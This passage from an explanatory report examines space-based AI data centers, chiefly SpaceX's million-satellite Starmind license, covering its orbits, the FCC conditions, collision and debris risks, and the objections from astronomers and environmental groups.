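| Three-Body Computing Constellation | AI processors on imaging satellites | Not reported | First 12 satellites launched in May 2025; more than 2,000 planned |
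| Axiom Space and Spacebilt | Data-center node on the International Space Station | A share of the station's 100 kilowatts | Planned for 2027 |
| Cowboy Space | Nvidia's planned space module | 1 megawatt per rocket stage | First node planned for early 2027; first rocket by the end of 2028 |

China's Three-Body constellation has the most satellites in orbit of the five, but its first 12 together match only about four H100s at the rated speed mentioned earlier. They may still outperform Kepler's ten satellites, which The Journal of Space Commerce's *Space-Based Compute* (2026) in April called the largest computing cluster in orbit. If Kepler's forty Orin chips are the type Sidus Space uses, their combined speed is less than half that of the Chinese satellites, although they may be a faster version. Both networks can divide up the analysis of images, but neither launch is evidence that satellites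 can train a large model together.

The Journal of Space Commerce also reports that Axiom Space, which is developing a commercial space station, and its partner Spacebilt aim to have a node on the International Space Station by 2027. Astronauts could replace a failed part there, which is an advantage over a free-flying satellite. Salem El Nimri of Amazon Web Services said at a conference in April that the main issue on a station is maintaining the hardware, while a network of satellites needs software to coordinate the work, according to Via Satellite. But the station's solar panels produce only about 100 kilowatts on average, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That is less than a single 120-kilowatt rack needs, and the crew and experiments need most of it.

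Cowboy Space, a startup formerly known as Aetherflux, wants to build much larger units. A rocket's upper stage normally becomes waste after releasing its satellite. Cowboy would build a 1-megawatt data center into the stage and leave it in orbit. About eight racks could then communicate by cable, and only links between stages would need lasers. The startup Orbital Compute plans as many as 100,000 satellites with a combined 10 gigawatts, or 100 kilowatts each, according to Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies*.

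Cowboy has raised $275 million. In June, the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) listed its request for 20,000 satellites at altitudes of 700 to 1,000 kilometers. At a megawatt each, 25 satellites would match the 25-megawatt power limit in several Ohio towns. But Cowboy has to develop the rocket as well as the data center. The rocket would be larger than a Falcon 9 and carry 20 to 25 tons, according to *Startup Cowboy is developing a rocket with upper stages*.

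The schedule for the first node already looks doubtful. ISS Tracker's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets* says the node will use Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module and fly early in 2027. But The Next Web reported in August that the module did not exist yet and that Starcloud, which is helping Nvidia develop it, hoped to fly one in late 2028.

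## SpaceX's Starmind: permission for one million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC for permission to fly up to one million satellites as a data center, a system it now calls Starmind. That is more than eleven times as many satellites as Starcloud requested. The FCC approved part of SpaceX's request on November 25.

SpaceX starts from a much stronger position than the startups because it builds its own rockets and already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). But those satellites provide internet service and other communications. EconoTimes pointed out that nothing in the order shows that any Starmind satellite is operating.

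### A three-ton satellite

SpaceX (2026) put each satellite's mass at 3,000 kilograms and its total area at 800 square meters in a letter to the FCC on May 29. The body and radiators account for 100 square meters, which leaves about 700 for solar panels. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives each satellite's size as 70 to 75 meters, about the length of a Boeing 747.

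SpaceX projected in its application that launching a million tons of satellites a year would provide 100 gigawatts of AI computing, according to Introl (2026). That is 100 kilowatts per ton, or 300 kilowatts for a 3-ton satellite. The 700 square meters of solar panels in the May letter look too small for this. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, so the panels would receive about 950 kilowatts. Ordinary silicon cells would convert roughly a fifth of that, or 190 kilowatts, into electricity. Reaching 300 kilowatts would take cells that are more than 30% efficient, which exist but cost far more.

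The projection may refer to a later model, since SpaceX plans different hardware for different orbits. For the satellite in the letter, 200 kilowatts is a reasonable upper estimate and matches Starcloud's plan. At that power, 125 satellites would reach the 25-megawatt limit in several Ohio towns, and a million would total 200 gigawatts.

### Orbits and links

SpaceX first requested altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. When the FCC asked for specifics, the company listed six groups of orbital shells. A shell is a thin layer of satellites at one altitude. The last column of the table is calculated from SpaceX's figures.

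| Altitude | Inclination to the equator | Shells | Maximum number of satellites | Distance between neighbors in the same orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550–568 km | 26–32° | 10 | 99,900 | 131 km |
| 565–585 km | 97.7° | 10 | 99,980 | 9 km |
| 686–718 km | 30° | 25 | 249,750 | 133 km |
| 707–744 km | 97.2° | 22 | 244,860 | 8 km |
| 946–978 km | 30° | 25 | 249,750 | 138 km |
| 967–1,002 km | 99.4° | 22 | 253,880 | 8 km |

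The maximums for the groups add up to almost 1.2 million, so SpaceX can decide later how to divide its million satellites among them. Whatever it decides, at least 800,000 satellites in a full constellation would fly above 600 kilometers, where a dead satellite stays in orbit much longer than it would at lower altitudes.

The orbits at 97 to 99 degrees pass close to the poles and are sun-synchronous. Earth's bulge at the equator turns their planes by about one degree a day, which keeps them at roughly the same angle to the Sun as Earth moves around it. A satellite whose orbit follows the line between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time. Only a few planes per shell can follow that line, which is probably why SpaceX puts thousands of satellites in each plane.

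A satellite in a 30-degree orbit gets less sunlight. At 700 kilometers, it can spend up to 35 minutes of each 99-minute orbit in Earth's shadow, when it has to run on batteries or slow down its processors. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the January application, justifies both kinds of orbit by citing solar power and the world's demand for AI computing. SpaceX's later filings refer to "near-constant" solar power, which at most about 600,000 of the million satellites would get.

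Starmind satellites would communicate by laser with each other and with Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. Starlink would carry the traffic to and from the ground, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX describes Starlink's laser network as having petabit capacity. One petabit per second shared among a million satellites would give each 1 gigabit per second. That is ample for text questions and answers, although Starlink's internet customers also need capacity.

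This design suits inference much better than training. Google's Project Suncatcher would place satellites 100 to 200 meters apart so that very fast laser links can join them into one machine. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would not deliberately operate close to other spacecraft, and neighboring satellites in the same orbit would be about 8 kilometers apart.

### What the order allows

The FCC labeled its decision, order DA 26-1273, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". It approved shells from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, which excludes the upper two-thirds of the range SpaceX originally requested but includes everything on the company's May list.

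SpaceX may use two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 gigahertz from satellites to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz from the ground to satellites, but only to track and control its satellites as a backup or in an emergency. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators in those bands and can't claim protection from their signals. If SpaceX's signals cause documented harmful interference, it must stop sending them immediately until it has solved the problem.

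The FCC also set four deadlines. The third column shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to add per day if it met each deadline only on the last day.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Satellites added per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

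At the final pace, SpaceX would add as many satellites about every 16 days as it has in orbit today. It would also have to replace old ones, and a constellation of a million satellites that each last five years needs almost 550 replacements a day.

SpaceX asked for no deployment deadlines. The normal rule gives an operator six years to deploy half its satellites and nine years to deploy the rest. In *Waiver Requests* (2026), SpaceX argued that this rule exists to stop operators from hoarding radio frequencies, and that Starmind would claim no priority over anyone. The FCC kept deadlines but loosened them, requiring SpaceX to deploy only a tenth of its satellites within nine years.

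Newsweek reported that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. But CircleID, EconoTimes and Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) all report a 2040 deadline for completing the constellation. Most likely, SpaceX can stop early but would then lose permission for the satellites it hasn't launched, as usually happens under FCC rules.

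The FCC can also move the deadlines. In June 2026 it excused Amazon from a July 30 deadline to deploy 1,616 internet satellites, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). In return, Amazon lost its priority in the use of radio frequencies until March 2028. SpaceX had opposed the extension. The FCC could not penalize Starmind in the same way, because Starmind has no such priority.

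Every January 1 and July 1, SpaceX must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth during the period and how many it has removed from operation. These reports will be the easiest way for outsiders to tell whether the plan is progressing. As Newsweek describes the requirement, SpaceX does not have to report how much computing the satellites do, so a satellite could count as a success even if its processors were idle.

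### What a license establishes

With the license, SpaceX can now raise money, order parts and build satellites with much less risk that the FCC will refuse to let them operate. The 15-year license period starts only when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

The FCC is mainly a radio regulator, and its review covers frequencies, orbits and debris. It didn't need to decide whether a GPU in orbit can compete with one on the ground, so the license doesn't show that the computers will work in orbit or that customers will pay for them. Launches need separate approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. In January, SpaceX had not yet submitted Starmind to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use between countries.

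FCC approval is not strong evidence that the critics were wrong, either, because the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly sided with SpaceX early on. On March 11, five days after Amazon filed its objections, Carr wrote on X that Amazon would be roughly 1,000 satellites short at its own upcoming deadline and should worry about that instead of filing petitions against companies launching thousands.

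Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches at Bond University, told Newsweek that a national license alone shouldn't settle a decision with global effects. The United States remains responsible for SpaceX's satellites under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but every other country with satellites will have to maneuver around them. No international body currently has the power to grant or refuse a license for them, so the FCC's conditions are the main binding limits.

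### Interference

The satellite internet company Viasat and Amazon Leo, Amazon's internet constellation, asked the FCC to reject the application. SpaceX answered them on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). In it, SpaceX accuses both companies of fearmongering and asks the FCC to cancel Viasat's licenses, so its account of their arguments is unlikely to be generous.

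Viasat warned about radio interference from Starmind. SpaceX replied that Viasat had assumed every satellite would transmit continuously, and that the radios are for satellites whose lasers have failed. It told the FCC in May that normally no satellites are transmitting by radio at any one time.

SpaceX has the stronger argument. Even if one satellite in a thousand had laser trouble at once, the 1,000 radios in use would be spread around the planet, and the order binds SpaceX to its promise to use the radios only as a backup.

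But SpaceX warned in its May letter that extra restrictions on the backup radio could lead to the loss of satellites. When the lasers fail, the radio may be the only way to control a satellite from the ground. If the radio interferes with another operator and SpaceX has to switch it off under the condition on interference, the satellite could become a collision hazard.

### Crowding and the 0.005% figure

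Amazon argued that Starmind would take up too much of low Earth orbit. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between 500 and 2,000 kilometers in altitude.

The arithmetic is correct. SpaceX imagined a tube 1 kilometer wide around each orbital plane. Its March plan had 1,544 planes, each with a circumference of roughly 45,000 kilometers, so the tubes have a combined volume of about 55 million cubic kilometers, which is 0.005% of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers.

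However, most of those 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers are at altitudes where Starmind wouldn't fly. Counting only the bands its satellites would use raises the share to about 0.07%, or 15 times as much. Even that share is a poor measure of crowding, because objects in these orbits move at more than 7 kilometers per second and can collide where their paths cross, however little of the volume they fill.

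A better measure is how often objects come close to each other. The March plan had almost 500,000 satellites between 686 and 744 kilometers in altitude. If they were spread evenly, a piece of debris in that band would pass within a kilometer of a Starmind satellite about every 40 minutes. Few of those passes would be close enough to require a maneuver, but SpaceX would have to predict all of them.

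The satellites also cross each other's paths. In a shell with 30 inclined planes, each pair of planes crosses at two points, which makes 870 crossings at nearly the same altitude. SpaceX can time its satellites to pass through these points in turn, much as it already does with Starlink. This works as long as each satellite keeps to its schedule.

Another operator's satellites wouldn't be part of that schedule. SpaceX says it claims no exclusive right to any shell and that its narrow bands leave room for several systems of similar size. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, accepted that operators can share low orbits but asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX has no right to particular shells. SpaceX called this a truism and objected to being the only company whose license would include it. The first company to fill a shell has an advantage regardless of its license terms,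 because a newcomer has to plan around the satellites already there.

Amazon argued that Starmind was too speculative to approve and that it would harm competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but the two complaints are easier to reconcile than it suggests, because a plan that never gets built can still discourage rivals if they avoid its orbits for years. Deadlines are the usual remedy, and SpaceX had asked for none.

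### Collision risk

SpaceX's best argument is its record. By March it had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and only one inactive satellite in orbit. Its satellites move out of the way when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 100,000, a threshold ten times as strict as the industry standard. Each made about 40 such maneuvers in 2025.

The count of inactive satellites slightly understates how many Starlink satellites have stopped working, because it leaves out those that have already fallen from orbit. Starlink flies low enough for the atmosphere to pull dead satellites down within a few years. Most of Starmind would fly higher, where dead satellites stay in orbit longer.

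Scale is the larger issue. At 40 maneuvers per satellite per year, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, more than one every second. SpaceX aims to reduce the collision risk to 1 in a million or less with each maneuver. If every maneuver left exactly that risk, today's fleet of about 10,000 would average one collision every two and a half years, and Starmind would average 40 a year. The real numbers should be lower, since many maneuvers reduce the risk to below the target. But FCC rules normally let a company count the risk as zero while its satellites can maneuver, which is much harder to defend for a million satellites than for a hundred.

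Satellites that fail can't maneuver. In the May letter, SpaceX estimates how long a dead satellite below 600 kilometers would take to fall and how likely it is to hit a large object on the way down. The FCC's limit for that collision risk is 1 in 1,000. SpaceX counted only the body and radiators, which total 100 square meters, because its tests indicated that an impact on the thin solar panels produces very little debris. The last column shows roughly what the risk would be for the full 800 square meters.

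| Altitude and inclination | Time to fall | Risk for the body and radiators | Risk for the whole satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km, 30° | 1.2 years | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 470 |
| 568 km, 30° | 1.6 years | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 390 |
| 565 km, 97.7° | 1.5 years | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 280 |
| 585 km, 97.7° | 1.9 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 180 |

All four orbits meet the limit if the panels don't count, and none do if they count in full. SpaceX's reasoning is plausible for a small fragment that punches through a panel, but less convincing for a collision with another satellite, whose heavy body might strike the panel.

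SpaceX says more than 99% of its satellites complete their planned disposal. If 1% of the 200,000 satellites below 600 kilometers failed in orbit, SpaceX's figures imply about one collision per generation of satellites. That may be tolerable. The company would start in these low shells, where it can find design faults before moving higher.

SpaceX postponed the analysis for the other 800,000 satellites. It asked the FCC to approve the entire fleet on the condition that SpaceX supply the missing debris information before deploying anything above 600 kilometers. A dead Starcloud satellite of the same weight could take 16 years to fall from 850 kilometers, and Starmind's highest shells are 150 kilometers higher. A 1% failure rate among the 800,000 satellites would leave 8,000 dead ones per generation, and dead satellites from several generations could accumulate before the first ones came down.

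Debris too small to track is a separate danger because satellites can't dodge it. SpaceX is designing each satellite so that the chance that such an impact will leave it unable to steer itself to disposal is less than 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times as strict as the FCC's limit, but in a fleet of a million it would still allow up to 100 disabled satellites, compared with 10,000 at the FCC's limit. Rules for individual satellites don't ensure that a constellation of this size is safe, which is the strongest reason to take the competitors' complaint seriously despite their commercial interest.

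### Blocked launches

Amazon also warned that Starmind would form a "wall of satellites" in the way of other companies' rockets. SpaceX called the idea absurd. It has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without serious trouble finding launch times, it publishes its satellites' predicted positions, and it has moved some of them to make way for Amazon's own launches.

A rough calculation suggests that both companies are exaggerating. Suppose a rocket bound for a high orbit climbs through the shells at 2 kilometers per second, satellites pass it at 8 kilometers per second, and it has to stay at least 5 kilometers from each one. With 11,000 satellites in orbit, more than 99% of possible launch times would be safe. With a million spread evenly around the planet, about 60% would be safe, or only about 15% if the rocket had to stay 10 kilometers from each satellite.

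So SpaceX's experience with Starlink is of little use in predicting the effects of a constellation almost a hundred times as large. But satellites move so fast that a gap usually opens within seconds, and many rockets can wait that long. Missions that have to launch at an exact moment would be affected most. Gaps might also be rarer than average for launches from Florida, because satellites in 30-degree orbits spend much of their time near 30 degrees north and south, and Cape Canaveral is at 28.5 degrees north.

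### Where old satellites go

Retired satellites below 600 kilometers would burn up in the atmosphere. SpaceX wants the option of raising higher ones to storage orbits above 2,000 kilometers or sending them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC requires satellites in low Earth orbit to re-enter within five years of finishing their work, and it deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption.

SpaceX's reasons are partly sound. A satellite that climbs out of low Earth orbit doesn't have to descend through the busiest altitudes. It also doesn't burn up in the upper atmosphere, which avoids a separate controversy over the effects of burning satellites there. SpaceX suggests that someone could eventually recycle the stored hardware.

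But storage orbits leave the problem to later generations. SpaceX promises that each stored satellite will have less than a 1% chance of a collision over 100 years. For 800,000 satellites, that limit would allow up to 8,000 collisions in a century. Sending satellites into orbit around the Sun avoids this, but with the slow, efficient thrusters they use, leaving Earth takes roughly 16 times the change in speed needed to climb from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers. Each satellite would have to carry much more propellant, leaving less room for computers.

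The FCC was right to wait for SpaceX to choose its disposal orbits before settling this. Until then, the company has permission to fly satellites in the upper shells but only one approved way to remove satellites from them.

### Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy

Six days after the order, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a powerful computer that satellites like these could carry. It is the space version of Vera Rubin and combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, the central processors that prepare data and coordinate the work. Nvidia plans it for 2027 and is aiming for a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on the ground.

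Weight matters far more on a 3-ton satellite than in a building. An earlier Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs weighs about 1.4 tons, almost half of the satellite's mass. A third of that would be under half a ton, which leaves room for solar panels, radiators and thrusters.

The GPUs in one rack communicate by cable, so a single satellite could run inference on a very large model by itself, which would avoid most of the difficulties of linking satellites by laser. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and 72 modern data-center GPUs have several times that much memory.

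A satellite with 200 kilowatts could run only one Kyber Galaxy rack if the rack needs at least the 120 kilowatts that a typical modern GPU rack uses. Putting one rack on each of a million satellites would require 72 million GPUs, not counting replacements.

The mass and volume figures are design targets, and Nvidia would still have to show that the computer works for years in orbit. If Rubin GPUs made silent errors as often as Google's TPU would at 150 rads a year, 72 of them would produce almost two errors a day, and the higher Starmind shells are likely to have more radiation than that. The 2027 date is also somewhat doubtful, because Nvidia's Space-1 module still didn't exist in August. SpaceX can wait, since its license doesn't require a first satellite until 2033.

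### What SpaceX tells regulators and investors

In its January application, SpaceX called a million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", Fortune (2026) reported. Such a civilization would use all the energy its star gives off. At 200 gigawatts, Starmind would use about one part in two thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

In its March filing, SpaceX told the FCC that no other way of building essential computing capacity was as cost-effective, used energy as efficiently or did as little environmental harm. After the approval, Musk called the satellites a "great asset to America and the world", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* (2026).

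SpaceX has warned investors, however, that orbital computing is unproven and may never be profitable. This contradicts its claim that the technology is already the most cost-effective option, so at least one of the two statements doesn't reflect the company's real view of the evidence.

Companies that sell shares have good reason to list every serious risk, because investors can sue over one left out. The warning therefore doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail. But the company had just as strong a reason to sound confident to the FCC, and confidence also helped when it sold shares to the public in June. According to *Orbital Data Centers* (Struhsaker, 2026), SpaceX sought a valuation of $1.77 trillion, while some analysts, including Morningstar, thought it should be below $1 trillion. The investor warning is probably more reliable than what SpaceX told the FCC, since legal protection was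 all the company gained by making orbital computing look worse than it is.

Musk said this fall that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Matching that in orbit would take at least 50,000 Starmind satellites, and the license gives SpaceX until 2035 to have its first 100,000 in operation.

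## Environmental and astronomical objections to Starmind

The FCC received well over a thousand public comments on SpaceX's application. The complaints are mostly about the night sky and the upper atmosphere, and they come more from astronomers and national environmental groups than from the residents of any one town. Data centers in space "would be visible from everybody's backyard", one expert said in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*

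### The request for an environmental review

On July 8, 2026, Environment America, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied their combined effects. Lawyers from the nonprofit Earthjustice wrote the groups' *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026).

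The groups wanted a single review of all the pending applications: SpaceX's million satellites, Starcloud's 88,000, Blue Origin's 51,600 and Cowboy Space's 20,000. They argued that separate reviews would miss the cumulative harm, and cited a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that agencies must consider related proposals together. They also had a precedent from 2008, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FCC had wrongly dismissed a similar petition about communications towers and migratory birds.

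The review would have compared the plans with alternatives, including a constellation of at most a few hundred satellites. It would also have considered license conditions, such as a binding limit on brightness and approval in batches, with the effects of each batch checked before the next was approved.

On September 30, the FCC instead voted to drop environmental reviews for satellites, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). It approved Starmind eight weeks later. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the order treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside the agency's jurisdiction.

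The dispute will probably continue. Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* includes the statement, "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will." Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that in early December, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the approval. FCC staff issued the order under delegated authority, so opponents normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before they can go to court. The same groups asked for such a review in August with PEER's *Petition* (2026) against the approval of a satellite from Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to light places on Earth with orbiting mirrors.

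### How bright a million satellites would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a larger number means a fainter object. For two objects that send the observer amounts of light F₁ and F₂, the difference in magnitude is:

m₁ − m₂ = 2.5 × log₁₀(F₂ / F₁)

Five magnitudes therefore correspond to a factor of 100, and one magnitude to a factor of about 2.5.

| Object | Magnitude | Brightness compared with SpaceX's goal |
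|---|---|---|
| Full Moon | −12.7 | 76 million times |
| Venus at its brightest | −4.8 | 50,000 times |
| Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky | −1.5 | 2,500 times |
| The North Star | 2 | 100 times |
| Faintest stars most people can see under a dark sky | 6 | 2.5 times |
| SpaceX's goal for a Starmind satellite | 7 | – |

SpaceX told the FCC in March that it aims to keep its operational satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which would make them invisible to nearly everyone without binoculars. The International Astronomical Union and other astronomical organizations recommend that threshold.

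That is a demanding goal for a satellite with an area of 800 square meters. A magnitude 7 satellite 700 kilometers directly overhead looks only as bright as a sunlit piece of white paper slightly smaller than a letter-size page would at that distance. Satellites can look dimmer from the ground because panels that face the Sun can be almost edge-on to people below, and smooth surfaces can reflect sunlight away from them. SpaceX is testing ways to shade or tilt the body, radiators and solar panels. But PEER pointed out that the company had not yet developed these techniques, and the petition cites a 2025 study by Mallama and Cole in which existing constellations exceeded the astronomers' brightness limits.

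The American Astronomical Society, the main professional body for American astronomers, ran preliminary simulations of a million satellites. In the simulations, tens of thousands were visible to the naked eye worldwide, and satellites far outnumbered stars over much of the globe for much of the night.

A rough calculation suggests this is possible. People can see about 5,000 stars without a telescope, and about half are above the horizon at any time. If SpaceX's million satellites were spread evenly around the planet, about 50,000 would be above the horizon. An observer would see as many satellites as stars if one in twenty of these were sunlit and bright enough. If every satellite met SpaceX's goal, the observer would see almost none. The society filed its forecast before SpaceX told the FCC how large the satellites would be, so the number is much less certain than the basic point that people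 would easily notice if SpaceX missed its goal.

The satellites' visibility would also depend on the time and place. Satellites that follow the line between day and night are above the horizon only within roughly 3,000 kilometers of that line. Near the equator, people could see them for about two hours after sunset and two hours before sunrise. In northern Europe in summer, they could be visible all night.

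SpaceX's goal covers only "operational" brightness, which leaves out satellites on their way up or down. Starlink satellites take 15 to 17 days to climb and about three months to descend. At that pace, with almost 550 replacements a day, nearly 9,000 Starmind satellites would be climbing at any time, and about 50,000 would be descending if all of them returned to the atmosphere. SpaceX says it also takes brightness during these periods seriously, but it has set no numerical goal for them.

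The petition also warns that light at night can disturb sleep, raise the risk of cancer and harm wildlife. This is one of its weaker arguments, because the evidence is largely about much brighter sources, such as lamps on the ground. Fifty thousand satellites at magnitude 7 would give about as much light as Venus, or 1/1,500 of a full Moon. Even at magnitude 4, they would give only about 1% of a full Moon. A more plausible concern is that moving points of light might confuse birds that navigate by the stars, even without lighting the ground.

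### Telescopes and radio astronomy

Keeping satellites no brighter than magnitude 7 would protect the view from a backyard much better than the view through a large telescope. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can detect objects of about magnitude 24 in a 30-second exposure. A magnitude 7 satellite is about 6 million times as bright as that and leaves a streak as it crosses the image in a few seconds. If the satellite is fainter than magnitude 7, software can correct most of the false signals that the streak causes elsewhere in the image, but the data under the streak are lost.

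A million satellites, if all were sunlit and evenly spread, would leave almost 20 streaks in each Rubin exposure taken straight up. Today's 11,000 SpaceX satellites would leave one streak in about every six exposures. The petition cites a projection by Hu and colleagues (2022) that Rubin would lose 10% of its observing time if it avoided Starlink and OneWeb satellites. The telescope avoids satellites by pointing at gaps between them, and with 20 streaks per image hardly any gaps would remain.

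The American Astronomical Society says that so many satellites "would blind us to incoming hazardous asteroids". "Blind" is probably too strong, since astronomers can combine several images to remove satellite streaks. But they can search for asteroids close to the Sun only during twilight, when most of the satellites overhead are sunlit.

Moving telescopes to space doesn't solve the problem. Hubble flies lower than any of Starmind's planned shells, so the satellites would pass in front of it. Before SpaceX applied for Starmind, Borlaff and colleagues (2025) estimated that constellations already proposed could contaminate a third of Hubble's images and up to 92% of those from some other space telescopes.

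Infrared telescopes detect heat. A satellite's computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the satellite has to radiate into space, and dark paint can't reduce the amount. SpaceX acknowledges that no widely accepted limits exist for infrared light from satellites and says it will develop guidelines with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many American observatories.

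Radio telescopes face two problems, one of which is deliberate transmissions. SpaceX has a good answer to that one, because Starmind's radios are only a backup. The company also has an agreement with NSF and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory under which Starlink satellites avoid pointing their beams at sensitive telescopes, and SpaceX says nobody has reported harmful interference.

The other problem is radio noise that leaks from a satellite's electronics. Astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, have already detected it from Starlink satellites. SpaceX's March reply on radio astronomy discusses only the transmitters. A satellite full of GPUs could leak much more noise than a communications satellite, and switching off its radio wouldn't stop the leak. Better shielding might be enough, but without a published design or an enforceable limit, astronomers have little basis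 for judging whether it would be.

### Metal and soot in the upper atmosphere

Replacing almost 550 satellites a day would mean launching about 200,000 a year, and about as many would come down. The table's figures were calculated assuming that each satellite weighs 3 tons and is 30% aluminum by weight. The meteoroid figures are approximate.

| Material entering the atmosphere | Tons per year |
|---|---|
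| 200,000 Starmind satellites | 600,000 |
| Aluminum in those satellites | 180,000 |
| Aluminum oxide, if all of that aluminum burned | 340,000 |
| Natural meteoroids | 15,000 |
| Aluminum in the meteoroids | 150 |

Starmind would therefore bring about 40 times as much material into the atmosphere as meteoroids do, and more than a thousand times as much aluminum. The total would be lower if SpaceX moved its higher satellites to storage orbits or into orbit around the Sun. If only the 200,000 satellites below 600 kilometers re-entered, they would still bring in about 120,000 tons a year, eight times the amount from meteoroids.

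Some of the metal could also reach the ground. The petition cites an estimate that about 40% of a satellite's mass can survive re-entry. SpaceX says no piece of its satellites will land with more than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a 1-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 meters. Such a design is safer for people below, but it probably leaves more metal in the air.

Aluminum oxide particles can contribute to the loss of ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. They also reflect sunlight, which cools the air below. Scientists can detect metal from individual re-entries, and Wing and colleagues (2026) measured a plume of lithium from one Falcon 9 upper stage. But detecting a plume is not the same as measuring damage, and nobody has observed the effects of hundreds of thousands of tons a year.

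Launches add soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere. If each Starship carried 100 tons, SpaceX would need 6,000 launches a year. The petition cites a 2010 study by Ross and colleagues, in which 1,000 launches a year over a decade produced enough soot to affect the climate about as much as ordinary air travel. Multiplying that result by six would be misleading because the study modeled hydrocarbon rockets in general. Starship burns methane, which tends to produce less soot per ton of fuel, but it also burns far more fuel than most rockets.

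### SpaceX's replies

SpaceX concedes that scientists don't fully understand how satellites burn up. It told the FCC that it would begin with far fewer satellites than the license allows, measure the effects and adjust if necessary before expanding. It also offered to time some re-entries so that researchers could observe them.

This is a sensible way to learn, and Starlink re-entries can provide data before Starmind flies. But most Starmind satellites would come down about five years after launch, and SpaceX could have launched many more by then. The license's deadlines also give the company a reason to keep expanding. SpaceX did not say what level of pollution would make it stop. The groups propose approval in batches, which would use the same kind of evidence but leave the decision to the FCC.

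SpaceX also argues that data centers in orbit do less environmental harm than those on the ground because they save land, cooling water and fossil fuel. It is probably right about carbon dioxide. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane, which produces about 2,800 tons of carbon dioxide, or 85 tons for each of 33 satellites. A gas power plant would emit about 3,500 tons to supply 200 kilowatts for five years. Manufacturing the satellites would reduce the advantage, and a ground data center that ran on solar or nuclear power could eliminate most of it.

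However, a ground data center doesn't put aluminum in the stratosphere, so low carbon emissions don't address the groups' main complaint. An environmental review could have weighed the well-understood harm from gas turbines against the poorly understood harm from re-entries, as a fair comparison would require.

### Whether environmental law applies in orbit

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but not to choose the least harmful option. Since 1986 the FCC has presumed that satellites need no detailed review unless there are special circumstances. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC hadn't explained why this presumption was still appropriate for large constellations.

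The legal dispute depends heavily on the word "entirely" in NEPA, which excludes decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". SpaceX argues that satellites operate outside the country, even while they leave orbit, and that other agencies already review the effects of launches. The groups reply that the exclusion can't apply to a project that changes the night sky over American parks and the air over American cities.

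SpaceX can cite a ruling by the D.C. Circuit (2024), which upheld the FCC's decision not to require an environmental review of second-generation Starlink satellites. DarkSky, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, had asked for the review, and the FCC refused because its own rules didn't require one. But a ruling about the FCC's rules for Starlink doesn't settle whether environmental law itself can apply to a million data centers in orbit.

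The law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) describes an older case that favors the groups. The D.C. Circuit applied NEPA to a federal agency's plan to burn food waste at a research station in Antarctica because the agency had made its decision in the United States and no other country had recognized sovereignty there. Both points also apply to a satellite license, though later rulings have been more cautious about applying American laws abroad.

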